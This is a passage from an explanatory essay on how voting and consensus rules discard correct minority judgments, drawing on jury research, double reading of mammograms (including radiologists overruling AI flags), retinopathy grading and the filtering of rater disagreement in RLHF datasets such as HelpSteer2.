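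If the 12 jurors truthfully tell each other their clues, they all have the same information and the same reason to convict or acquit. Under the 90% standard, they should all vote guilty whenever at least seven clues point to guilt. Because discussion has removed their disagreement, the number of votes required no longer matters. The unanimous jury convicts 98.1% of guilty defendants and 0.4% of innocent ones, the same rates as under the seven-vote rule.

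That result holds only if the jurors want the same thing. A juror who demands more certainty than the others has a reason to hide evidence of guilt, and one who demands less has a reason to exaggerate it.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of volunteers a jury-like decision, with private clues and a correct answer that the researchers knew. They compared groups of three and six, majority and unanimity rules, and voting with and without deliberating first.

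The theory predicts that people will ignore their own clues more often in larger groups. If clues are right 80% of the time and convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, someone whose clue points to innocence should vote guilty 29% of the time in a group of three and 63% in a group of six. The experiment supported the general idea of strategic voting because, under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own clue pointed to innocence.

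The group decisions fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but the groups produced fewer. For the groups that did not deliberate, Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group results with a model in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often.

Suppose that, in the 12-person example with a 50% standard, every juror who means to vote guilty votes to acquit by mistake 5% of the time. One mistake is enough to prevent a conviction, so convictions of innocent people fall from 13.9% to 7.5%, and convictions of guilty people fall from 62.8% to 34%. Such mistakes make a group that must be unanimous less likely to accept something wrong, but also less likely to accept something right.

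*A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) reviews earlier experiments and reports that majority rule did better than unanimity when groups could not communicate, but that the gap largely disappeared once members held a straw poll or chatted before voting. In one of these experiments (Goeree and Yariv, 2011), members had conflicting interests that in theory should have made them lie, but most still told the truth.

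Breitmoser and Valasek then found a setting in which unanimity was better. The committee members shared an interest in the right decision, but each also received a personal payoff for voting a particular way. An expert on a drug committee, for example, may want to avoid blame for having approved a drug that turns out to be harmful. Under majority rule, such an expert can exaggerate the evidence for approval, then vote against the drug while colleagues approve it. This fails under unanimity because approval needs everyone's vote.

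The experiment compared majority rule and unanimity at two sizes of personal payoff. An estimated 20–26% of participants followed this free-riding strategy under majority rule, compared with zero under unanimity. Groups that had to be unanimous reported their information more truthfully, paid more attention to what others told them and chose the right option more often.

This is the best experimental argument for unanimity, and it is relevant to paid annotation, where people may also have private reasons to prefer one answer. But the benefit depends on members exchanging information before they vote, and annotators who work alone have no one to inform or mislead.

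### How often real juries hang

Real juries agree far more often than independent jurors would. The National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries* reports that 6% of felony jury trials in 30 state courts between 1996 and 1998 ended in a hung jury. The rest ended in conviction (71%), acquittal (19%) or another kind of mistrial (4%). Povilonis cites an average hung-jury rate of 6.2% in state felony trials from 1980 to 1997, and between 1.2% and 2% in federal trials. The rate also varied widely from place to place. Los Angeles County had 14.8%, while Pierce County in Washington State had only 0.1%.

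These figures are old, and courts do not record hung juries systematically, but the gap between about 6% in practice and 93% in the worked example is too large for bad data to explain. Part of the gap arises because jurors all hear the same evidence, which often points clearly one way. Their judgments are therefore far from independent, and many juries probably agree or nearly agree before they start talking. Deliberation must account for the rest of the gap.

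X's raters leave most notes undecided, partly because many get too few ratings, whereas a court gives every case a full jury. A juror who disagrees also has to stay and explain why, while a rater can move on to the next note.

### Whether jurors in the minority get a hearing

Requiring unanimity seems to change how juries talk. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) summarises experiments that gave mock juries the same case but different voting rules. Juries that did not need unanimity deliberated for less time. They were more likely to take a formal vote within the first ten minutes, and then voted often until they had enough votes for a verdict. Juries that needed unanimity delayed their first vote and discussed the evidence more thoroughly.

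The Charles Hamilton Houston Institute's *Amicus Brief Opposing Non-Unanimous Juries* (2009) goes further and argues that research conclusively shows that unanimous juries are more careful and reach verdicts closer to those judges consider correct. The brief is advocacy, however, and Povilonis quotes a review that found most scholars think the voting rule makes little difference to verdicts. The evidence that unanimity leads to longer and fuller discussion is stronger than the evidence that it leads to better decisions.

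A fuller hearing also seldom changes the outcome. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), still a standard source, the position that led on the first ballot prevailed about 90% of the time. Juries could produce this result without ignoring good arguments. In the worked example, seven or more of the 12 jurors would start on the right side 98% of the time, so a minority should usually lose. The study does not show how many of the jurors who changed their minds had been right.

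Some jurors may have given in without being convinced. When a jury is stuck, a judge may even encourage those in the minority to doubt themselves by giving an "Allen charge", named after an 1896 Supreme Court case. The instruction in that case told them to ask whether their judgment was sound, given that most of the other jurors did not share it. This reasoning is close to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, where a juror treats the other votes as evidence. It is sensible if the others reached their views separately, but less so if they persuaded one another.

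Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, describe a pressure unrelated to the evidence. They found that people whose vote would tip the result were more likely to favour punishment than they would otherwise have been, and seemed to adopt harsher views to justify their votes. A juror has such a vote when the jury needs ten votes and the other eleven jurors are split nine to two for conviction. When the verdict must be unanimous, a lone holdout always has the deciding vote.

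Researchers can look for such pressure by asking jurors for their private opinions, since a recorded verdict alone does not show whether the discussion persuaded a juror or the juror was tired of arguing. *A Jury of One* uses answers from about 3,500 jurors in four large urban courts, who reported their own opinions and verdict preferences after the trial.

Thresholds weaker than unanimity can also silence a minority. Louisiana began to allow verdicts by nine votes to three during the Jim Crow era, and according to Povilonis the purpose was to let juries convict Black defendants over the objections of Black jurors. Oregon adopted a ten-vote rule in 1934, after a single juror had prevented the murder conviction of a Jewish defendant. Both rules were pooled thresholds well above half, but they still allowed a large group to disregard a small one. Unanimity prevents this, as does a cross-group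 rule if its groups correspond to the people at risk of being outvoted.

In 49 states an acquittal must also be unanimous, so one juror can block it even when the other 11 have reasonable doubts. Oregon now requires 12 votes to convict but only 10 to acquit. Povilonis argues that other states should adopt a similar rule, because the case for demanding certainty before punishing someone does not apply to letting them go. The same reasoning suggests that a company should set its threshold for removing an AI answer separately from its threshold for approving one.

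### A veto without a discussion

In this research, the benefits of unanimity come mostly from jurors' discussions. Without discussion, a strict threshold has the same drawbacks but loses most of the benefits that offset them.

The five annotators in the earlier example each have a 30% chance of noticing that a chatbot has cited a nonexistent court case. Suppose a fault counts only when all five report it, whether they work separately or meet first. If they work separately, the company catches the fault 0.24% of the time. If they meet, one annotator who has noticed can show the others that no such case exists, and all five will then agree. The company therefore catches the fault whenever at least one of them has noticed it, which is 83% of the time.

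This works because anyone can check whether a court case exists. Discussion is less useful when people reject the source that would settle the matter, as some raters on X may have done with the county's records in the Los Angeles case. Discussion might have changed some minds, but the jury studies don't show that it would have.

The strategic correction in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model is also likely to fail between hostile camps. A juror with doubts votes guilty because 11 guilty votes are strong evidence of guilt. A partisan who sees the other side approve a note learns little, because the other side would probably have approved it anyway. They have no reason to set aside a private objection, so their camp still blocks the note even when the objection is mistaken. The honest-voting figures are therefore a better guide here than the equilibrium ones.

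Since 1967, English juries have been able to return a verdict by ten votes to two, but only after deliberating for at least two hours. Jurors must first try to persuade one another, and after that one or two of them can no longer block the verdict. The majority may simply wait out the two hours without listening. But the rule still gives a dissenter more of a chance than an immediate vote would, and it leads to fewer deadlocks than requiring unanimity throughout.

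### Verdicts without an answer key

Nobody can calculate a suppression rate for real juries, because researchers seldom know who was guilty. A hung jury may have spared an innocent defendant or a guilty one, and the 6% rate of hung juries includes both. According to the review *Jury Decision Making*, Kalven and Zeisel's main comparison was between juries' verdicts and the verdicts that others favoured, not between juries' verdicts and the truth. When a judge and a jury disagree, either may be wrong, and even when they agree, the same witness may have misled both.

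In laboratory experiments the right answer is known, but participants usually receive a simple clue of known reliability. They do not have to decide whether a witness is lying or put aside a dislike of the defendant. The experiments can therefore show how a voting rule changes people's incentives, but not how many correct verdicts real juries lose. A juror who gave way to the other 11 will rarely find out who was right, unlike two radiologists who disagree about a scan that a later biopsy can settle.

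## Medical image reading, where the right answer is later known

When two radiologists disagree about a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, it often becomes clear later who was right. If the screening programme recalls the woman, further tests show whether she has cancer. If it doesn't, a missed cancer may cause symptoms before her next screening (an interval cancer) or be found at that screening. Researchers can follow the women a programme did not recall to estimate how many correct warnings it discarded.

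### Two readers and the rules for recall

Double reading is standard in European breast screening. Two readers examine each mammogram, usually without seeing each other's opinion, and flag it if it looks suspicious. The programme can recall a woman if either reader flags her mammogram, or only if both do. It can also settle disagreements by arbitration, in which a third reader decides, or at a consensus meeting, where readers discuss the images. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a study of 46 English centres, found that 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Under all these rules, the default is that the woman hears nothing more until her next invitation.

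The same study suggests that second readers who can see the first reader's decision tend to copy it, especially when the first reader wants a recall. When they do, the programme has no record that the two might have disagreed, and the case does not go to arbitration.

### What happened to the women who were not recalled

BreastScreen Norway sends a mammogram to a consensus meeting if either of its two radiologists scores it 2 or higher on a five-point scale, where 2 means "probably benign". *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. For 35,818 of them, only one of the two radiologists gave a score of 2 or higher. The meetings recalled 8,810 of these women, of whom 697 had cancer, and dismissed the other 27,008. Of the dismissed women, 340 were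 later diagnosed with cancer, 97 before their next screening and 243 at that screening, two years later.

The table applies three rules to the 35,818 disagreements. Norway used the consensus meeting, and the other two rows show what would have happened if a recall had found all 340 later cancers.

| Recall rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Women without cancer recalled | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
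| Only if both readers flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,037 |
| After a consensus meeting | 8,810 | 697 | 8,113 | 340 |
| If either reader flags | 35,818 | 1,037 | 34,781 | 0 |

When only one of the two radiologists reading a mammogram flagged it, that radiologist was right at most 2.9% of the time. But the 697 cancers found this way made up 23% of all the cancers that screening detected. A rule requiring both readers to agree, the closest equivalent to a cross-group agreement rule, would have missed them all.

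On these figures, the consensus meetings had a suppression rate of 33% (340 of 1,037). That is probably too high, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the time, or may have grown somewhere other than the spot the radiologist noticed. Among women whom neither radiologist flagged, about 0.55% were diagnosed with cancer over the same period. At that rate, the dismissed women would have had about 147 cancers anyway. Subtracting those from both figures gives a suppression rate of 22% (193 of 890). A reasonable estimate of the rate is between a fifth and a third, although about a fifth of all the women had no follow-up screening in the data.

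The meetings also spared about 26,700 women an unnecessary recall. Compared with requiring both readers to agree, they recalled about 12 more women without cancer for each extra cancer they found. Recalling every woman either reader flagged would have added at least 78 such recalls for each further cancer found. The meetings are therefore easy to justify, but recalling every flagged woman is worthwhile only if missing a cancer for up to two years is at least 78 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

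Missing a cancer can do serious harm. The interval cancers in dismissed women had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% of those with data had spread to the lymph nodes. For cancers found promptly after one radiologist's flag, the figures were 11 mm and 16%. Not all of this difference comes from the delay, because fast-growing cancers are more likely to cause symptoms between screenings.

The ratio of 78 also reflects how readily Norwegian radiologists flag a mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch screenings under a rule that recalled a woman if either reader flagged her mammogram. The second reader added 612 recalls and 82 cancers, or about six and a half unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer. Under the same rule, the figure for all the Norwegian disagreements would have been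 about 34. Readers probably flag less often when they know that their flag alone will trigger a recall, so changing a programme's rule would also change how its readers behave.

### Smaller losses in the Netherlands and Ireland

*Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) examined 183 cases in which two radiologists still disagreed after discussing them. A panel of three other radiologists then read the images, and the programme referred the woman for tests if at least one panel member wanted it. Of the 89 women referred, 20 had cancer. Three of the 94 women who were not referred had a cancer at the suspicious spot when they returned two years later.

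Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* describes an Irish study by Nuala Healy and colleagues in which groups of three to five radiologists discussed 2,565 disagreements. The groups recalled 40% of the women and found 108 cancers. Of the women they did not recall, 1,285 came back for their next screening, and 12 of those had a cancer at the original site. Another eight women developed interval cancers.

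| | Norway | Netherlands | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 35,818 | 183 | 2,565 |
| Dismissed | 27,008 | 94 | about 1,540 |
| Cancers among women recalled | 697 | 20 | 108 |
| Later cancers among women dismissed | 340 | 3 | 20 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | about 26,700 | 91 | about 1,520 |
| Suppression rate | 22–33% | 13% | 16% |

The Dutch and Irish rates are lower partly because those studies mostly counted cancers at the original site, while the Norwegian one counted any later breast cancer. The Dutch rate is also based on only three missed cancers. The Irish data came from one centre with poor records of interval cancers, according to *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

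Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, tested a rule that sends a disagreement to a third reader only when the suspicion is low. If one reader strongly suspects cancer, the patient is still recalled directly. The rule would have reduced recalls without reducing the number of cancers detected.

It is less clear whether a group does better than a single third reader. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) covered 26 studies and found no evidence for the common belief that groups miss fewer cancers. As in a jury, one member can dominate, or people can say what they think the others want to hear. The review could not settle the question because too few studies had followed the dismissed women. One study lacked follow-up data for 58% of them.

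### When the dissenting reader is an AI system

The ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI system as a third independent reader at a Stockholm hospital. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women screened in 2021 and 2022. If either of two radiologists or the AI system flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area. The hospital found 269 cancers, 19 of which only the AI system had flagged.

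A later analysis compared what happened to mammograms depending on who had flagged them. The table uses figures from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist alone | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
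| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists recalled women three times as often when only a colleague had flagged the mammogram as when only the AI system had. But the women recalled after only the AI system flagged them were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The pattern was the same when two readers agreed. Women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI system were recalled more often than women flagged by one radiologist and the AI system, although cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled in the second group.

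These figures suggest that the radiologists required stronger evidence from an unfamiliar reader than from a colleague. Familiarity may not be the whole reason, since a score and an outline show little about why the AI system flagged an area. But the radiologists in the discussion were not necessarily those who had read the images, so there could also be nobody present to defend a colleague's flag.

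But the figures do not prove that the radiologists were unfair to the AI system. Suppose it flags 1,000 mammograms on its own. In 46, a radiologist can see the problem once it is pointed out, and the other 954 show only harmless marks. Radiologists who judged every flag by the same standard would still recall 46 women and find ten cancers. The high cancer rate would mean only that radiologists could easily tell the AI system's good flags from its bad ones.

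The cancer rate among recalled women also doesn't measure how many cancers the radiologists missed. The suppression rate is zero if none of the 954 dismissed women has cancer and 50% if ten of them do, but in both cases 22% of the recalled women have cancer. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the trial verified disease status only for women who tested positive and therefore could not measure sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches. They planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

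Older audits of human readers have the same gap. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports an English screening service's review of 5,635 arbitrated disagreements. The service found 128 cancers among the 1,519 women it had recalled but did not count cancers among the 4,116 it had dismissed.

### Following the women whose AI warnings were overruled

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing follow-up for a different AI system. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two English centres, with 39 months of follow-up. The two original human readers made the first decisions in one arm, and the AI replaced the second reader in the other. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated the cases in both arms, following each centre's usual rules.

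The study included 371 women whose cancers were found only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening. The table, calculated from the study's published rates, shows how many of these women each arm flagged and how many it would still have recalled after arbitration.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with later cancers flagged | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |
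| Share of these flags that survived | 41% | 25% |
| Share of flags on women without cancer that survived | 40% | 27% |

Before arbitration, the arm with the AI system had flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as the other arm. The arbitrators overruled enough of these flags to remove most of that advantage. In both arms, they were about as likely to uphold a flag on a woman with a later cancer as a flag on a woman without cancer, so arbitration did not help pick out these cancers. It worked far better for cancers that the original screening had caught, keeping about 93% of the correct flags in both arms.

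The arbitrators had some good reasons to overrule the AI system. Counting all types of cancer, they overruled it on 93 women who had the disease, and experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of them. The AI system had marked only the wrong places in 36 of these cases, the right place along with other areas in 20, and only the right place in 24. The other four women had more than one cancer, of which it had found one. The AI system also didn't use earlier mammograms, where the arbitrators could sometimes see that a suspicious area had not changed in years.

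They also correctly overruled the AI system on 2,307 women without cancer, or about 25 for each woman with cancer. Many programmes would accept that ratio. But the 24 cases in which the AI system marked the tumour and nothing else are a real loss, because two experienced readers still dismissed the warning.

Radiologists in Germany acted on an AI system's warnings more often than those in Stockholm. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system that alerts a radiologist who has judged a mammogram normal when the AI system rates it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 24% of the alerts led to a recall, compared with 4.6% of the mammograms that only the AI system flagged in Stockholm. The German alerts also led to about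 nine times as many cancer diagnoses per flag, so the radiologists may have been responding to better warnings. These figures also exclude any cancers among the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected.

A trial can avoid this problem by counting interval cancers in everyone it screens. The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with standard screening in about 106,000 women. Lund University reported in January 2026 that 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group developed interval cancers. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the comparison includes the women in both groups who were sent home after screening.

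### A majority vote compared with discussion

An older study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), compares a vote with a discussion among the same experts. It concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, which doctors grade from photographs on a five-step scale from none to the most severe form. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately. They then adjudicated every photograph they had disagreed on, discussing it until they settled on a grade.

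After discussion, the specialists rated 210 photographs as showing moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote had missed 25 of these, or 11.9%, and wrongly included ten others. Individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%, so voting helped, but they found more cases through discussion. The gap was larger for mild disease. Of the 335 photographs in which the specialists eventually agreed there was some retinopathy, the majority had called 80 healthy.

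The specialists discussed only photographs they had graded differently, so they had disagreed about each of the 25 missed cases. They knew which photographs to look at again because of that disagreement, which a majority label would have hidden. But they would not have noticed a mistake that all three had made.

The 11.9% is not a suppression rate like the mammography figures, because there was no biopsy or other independent test. The same three specialists produced the adjudicated grades, and they agreed on more precise definitions as they talked. Some of the "missed" cases may reflect a change in definition, and a persuasive specialist could have led the others to a wrong grade. Still, many errors involved visible details. When the team compared the adjudicated grades with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, the most common reason for a difference was a missed microaneurysm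 (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), followed by dust and other image faults that looked like disease.

The team also trained an AI model to grade the photographs, using more than 1.6 million images with unadjudicated grades. They used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose settings such as image resolution. The model performed about as well as individual specialists. The improvement over an earlier model can't be credited to the adjudicated labels alone, because the team also used more training data and a newer design, and did not test the same model with settings chosen by majority labels.

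The choice of labels affected how much improvement the team could measure. They scored each model by its AUC, which is 1 for a model that ranks every diseased image above every healthy one and 0.5 for guessing. For detecting mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution increased the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used adjudicated labels, but by only about 0.01 when they used majority labels. At the lowest resolution, a microaneurysm could occupy a single pixel or less. Higher resolution helped the model find small lesions that human graders often overlooked, and where the majority labels missed those lesions, some of the model's correct answers would have been scored as errors.

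## Disagreement among raters in RLHF data

In RLHF, the developer combines several people's ratings of each chatbot answer, or pair of answers, into one label, as happened with the retina photographs. Usually no later test shows who was right, and the reward model learns only from the labels. Dissent can be lost early, if the developer never hires the people who would disagree or removes raters who often do. It can also be lost later, if the developer discards the item or counts only the majority's choice.

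### How NVIDIA turned ratings into labels

Developers seldom describe how they clean their ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the process for a public NVIDIA dataset of 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three annotators scored each answer at first, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. An average of 3.41 annotators scored each answer, which implies that about one answer in five needed the extra pair.

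The team kept only the three scores closest to each other, so the extra ratings did not make the final label more representative. The company that supplied the annotators also removed ratings by people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores differed by more than two points. The finished dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

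Suppose an answer cites a nonexistent court case. One of the first three annotators notices and gives it a 1, while the other two give it a 4. Because of the gap, the team adds two more annotators, one of whom also notices. The five scores are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, so the team keeps the three 4s. The answer enters the dataset with a perfect score and perfect agreement, although two of the five annotators found the fault and the average of all five scores is 2.8.

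Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 during the project, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines explain some of that rise, but discarding outlying scores would have increased agreement even if the ratings were worthless. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, and keeping three matching votes would give perfect agreement. Majority votes have a similar effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agree more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders, but cautions that the majority may have overridden a defensible minority reading.

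For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators compare the two answers to each prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team again kept the three closest ratings, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the comparisons because the three ratings were more than two points apart, and 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero.

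Together, these filters mean that the reward model trains only on comparisons in which all the retained raters prefer the same answer. Because the scale has no zero, three ratings within two points of each other can favor different answers only if they mix −1s and 1s, and the average of such a mix always rounds to zero, which excludes the comparison. But the retained raters may not be all the raters. Ratings of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2 enter the training data as a 2, which doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the other answer. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 are excluded, even though two of the three raters agreed.

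NVIDIA used nearly the same procedure for a later dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain that large disagreements suggest a task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. In the second case, the discarded comparisons probably include some in which only one annotator caught a fault. The team also removed any comparison in which even one annotator marked both answers as invalid. A single annotator who sees that both answers cite invented cases can therefore keep the comparison out of training, but the reward model learns nothing about the fault.

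Developers also screen raters before the work starts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff for applicants. Anthropic did not select for agreement in a 2022 project, though it banned a few people whose work was very poor. Its researchers hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

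### What a three-to-two split becomes

Many reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores answer A higher than answer B by d points, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose three raters prefer A and two prefer B. A majority vote records only that A won, and training minimises −log P, which keeps falling as d grows. A soft label records that 60% of the raters chose A. Training then minimises

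−0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P),

which is lowest when P is exactly 0.6, or when d is about 0.41.

| Votes for A and B | Majority label | Score gap that fits it best | Soft label | Score gap that fits it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | no limit | 100% | no limit |
| 4 to 1 | 100% | no limit | 80% | 1.39 |
| 3 to 2 | 100% | no limit | 60% | 0.41 |

If the reward model already scores A two points higher than B, it predicts an 88% preference for A. Training on the majority label then widens the gap, while training on the soft label narrows it.

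A real reward model has to fit many similar comparisons at once, so the gap in reward between two answers does not grow forever. But majority labels still exaggerate how much people agree. If 60% of people prefer a certain kind of answer, panels of five will pick it by majority 68% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, larger panels will pick it more often still, so their majority labels hide more of the minority's preference.

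NVIDIA's best reward model also weighted each comparison by the strength of the preference. The comparison with ratings of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2 would therefore count twice as much as one with a slight but undisputed preference.

Training on soft labels still favors the majority's answer when the minority is right. If the two raters who preferred B did so because A cites an invented case, a 60% label still trains the reward model to score A higher, though by a smaller margin. Most reward models also give each answer a single number, which hides disagreement, as a note's expected intercept does, but some predict the whole distribution of ratings.

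### The case for discarding dissent

Most lone dissenters are wrong if raters are competent and make independent mistakes. Suppose each of five raters picks the better answer 80% of the time. The dissenter is right in 1.5% of four-to-one splits, while the minority is right in 20% of three-to-two splits.

These odds change if some items contain a fault that few people notice. Suppose one item in ten has such a fault, and each rater has a 30% chance of noticing it. A lone dissenter is then right in about 10% of four-to-one splits, and in 86% of those cases the dissenter has spotted a hidden fault. Ignoring the dissenter is still usually correct, so a developer who checks the filter on a random sample will find that it works well, even though it removes many of the ratings that caught hidden faults.

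Noisy labels also measurably harm the models trained on them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a study in which a small Llama model, trained on either of two noisier datasets, scored under 55% on a set of difficult chat comparisons where guessing scores 50%. In NVIDIA's own tests, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and found a similar pattern on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The model scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with a volunteer-made dataset called Open Assistant, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer.

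The comparison is good evidence for careful annotation but weaker evidence for discarding outlying ratings, because HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, better answers to rate and more thorough quality checks. The comparison does not include a version of HelpSteer2 with the outlying ratings left in.

A better test trains models on the same ratings under different rules. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, did this with toxicity ratings of 1,761 chatbot answers by 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They fine-tuned seven models under each rule and measured how much the models' toxicity scores fell:

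| Rule | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | 0.039 |

Requiring full agreement probably did so badly partly because it left little data to learn from. Raters differed on about 85% of answers, so the rule kept only around 260. The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both produce at most one label per answer. Some answers may have had no majority on the five-point scale, however. Averaging also preserves some dissent, since scores of 1, 1 and 4 average 2, while a majority vote gives 1.

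The experiment is a limited test of accuracy because another language model scored the toxicity, and a less toxic model is not necessarily closer to what the raters wanted. But it shows that a developer can lose most of the benefit of human ratings by requiring raters to agree.

### Three roles a rating can play

Whether a discarded rating is a loss depends on what the developer wanted from it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for ratings. A rating may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider. It may be evidence about something outside the company, such as whether a drug dose is correct or a community finds a word offensive. Or it may carry authority, because the annotators represent the public and act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature".

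"Minority-correct" has a different meaning in each role. The examples in the table are Coyne's, with evidence divided into facts and community standards.

| Role | Question for the annotators | When a minority rating is right |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers would have chosen the same tone |
| Evidence of a fact | Is the chatbot's advice on a medication dose correct? | The rating matches the medical facts |
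| Evidence of community standards | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Most of the community agrees with it, even though most of the annotators do not |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 American election, or decline? | No rating is right or wrong, but the procedure can be unfair |

When raters disagree about what a system's designers prefer, the designers can settle the question by looking at the item themselves. They can settle a disagreement about a medical fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, only if they have the expertise, and collecting more votes doesn't make a wrong answer correct. For disagreements about community standards, they need a more representative sample and a label that records the split, because the split is part of what they are trying to measure.

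When annotators act in the authority role, being outvoted is a normal result of a fair vote, but removing them from the pool because they are often outvoted takes away their say on every later question. Coyne criticises developers who want annotators to represent the public but then treat outliers as noise.

Vague instructions can mix the roles within one dataset. OpenAI's annotators were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Two annotators can then disagree because they are answering different questions, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why agreement is often low. The source of a disagreement can also be unclear in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness scores, so what looks like a difference in taste may often be a disagreement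 about a fact.

The election example is the least convincing part of Coyne's scheme. Coyne accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but argues that whether a chatbot should answer is a question of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel could then vote to withhold a true answer. If the panel also needed agreement across parties, either party could block the answer, much as raters on X blocked corrections about the Los Angeles vote count.

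### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Some questions have several good answers, so choosing a single winner can discard an answer that most raters accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Twenty Malaysians judged three AI-written answers to each of 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each accepted by two or more judges. A rule that picks the most accepted answer would keep only one of them. That rule would pick the answer from one set, labelled C, on only 14 prompts, although a majority of judges accepted it on 73.

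The 79% is less surprising than it looks, because the judges accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each judge had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. Ties also affected the count of wins, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

The judges' written reasons are better evidence that these answers had merit. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. The second answer lost the vote, but that doesn't mean any judge thought it was bad. If a developer trains a reward model to prefer the winner, the training data doesn't distinguish an acceptable runner-up from an answer that everyone rejected, unless it includes other comparisons that separate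 them.

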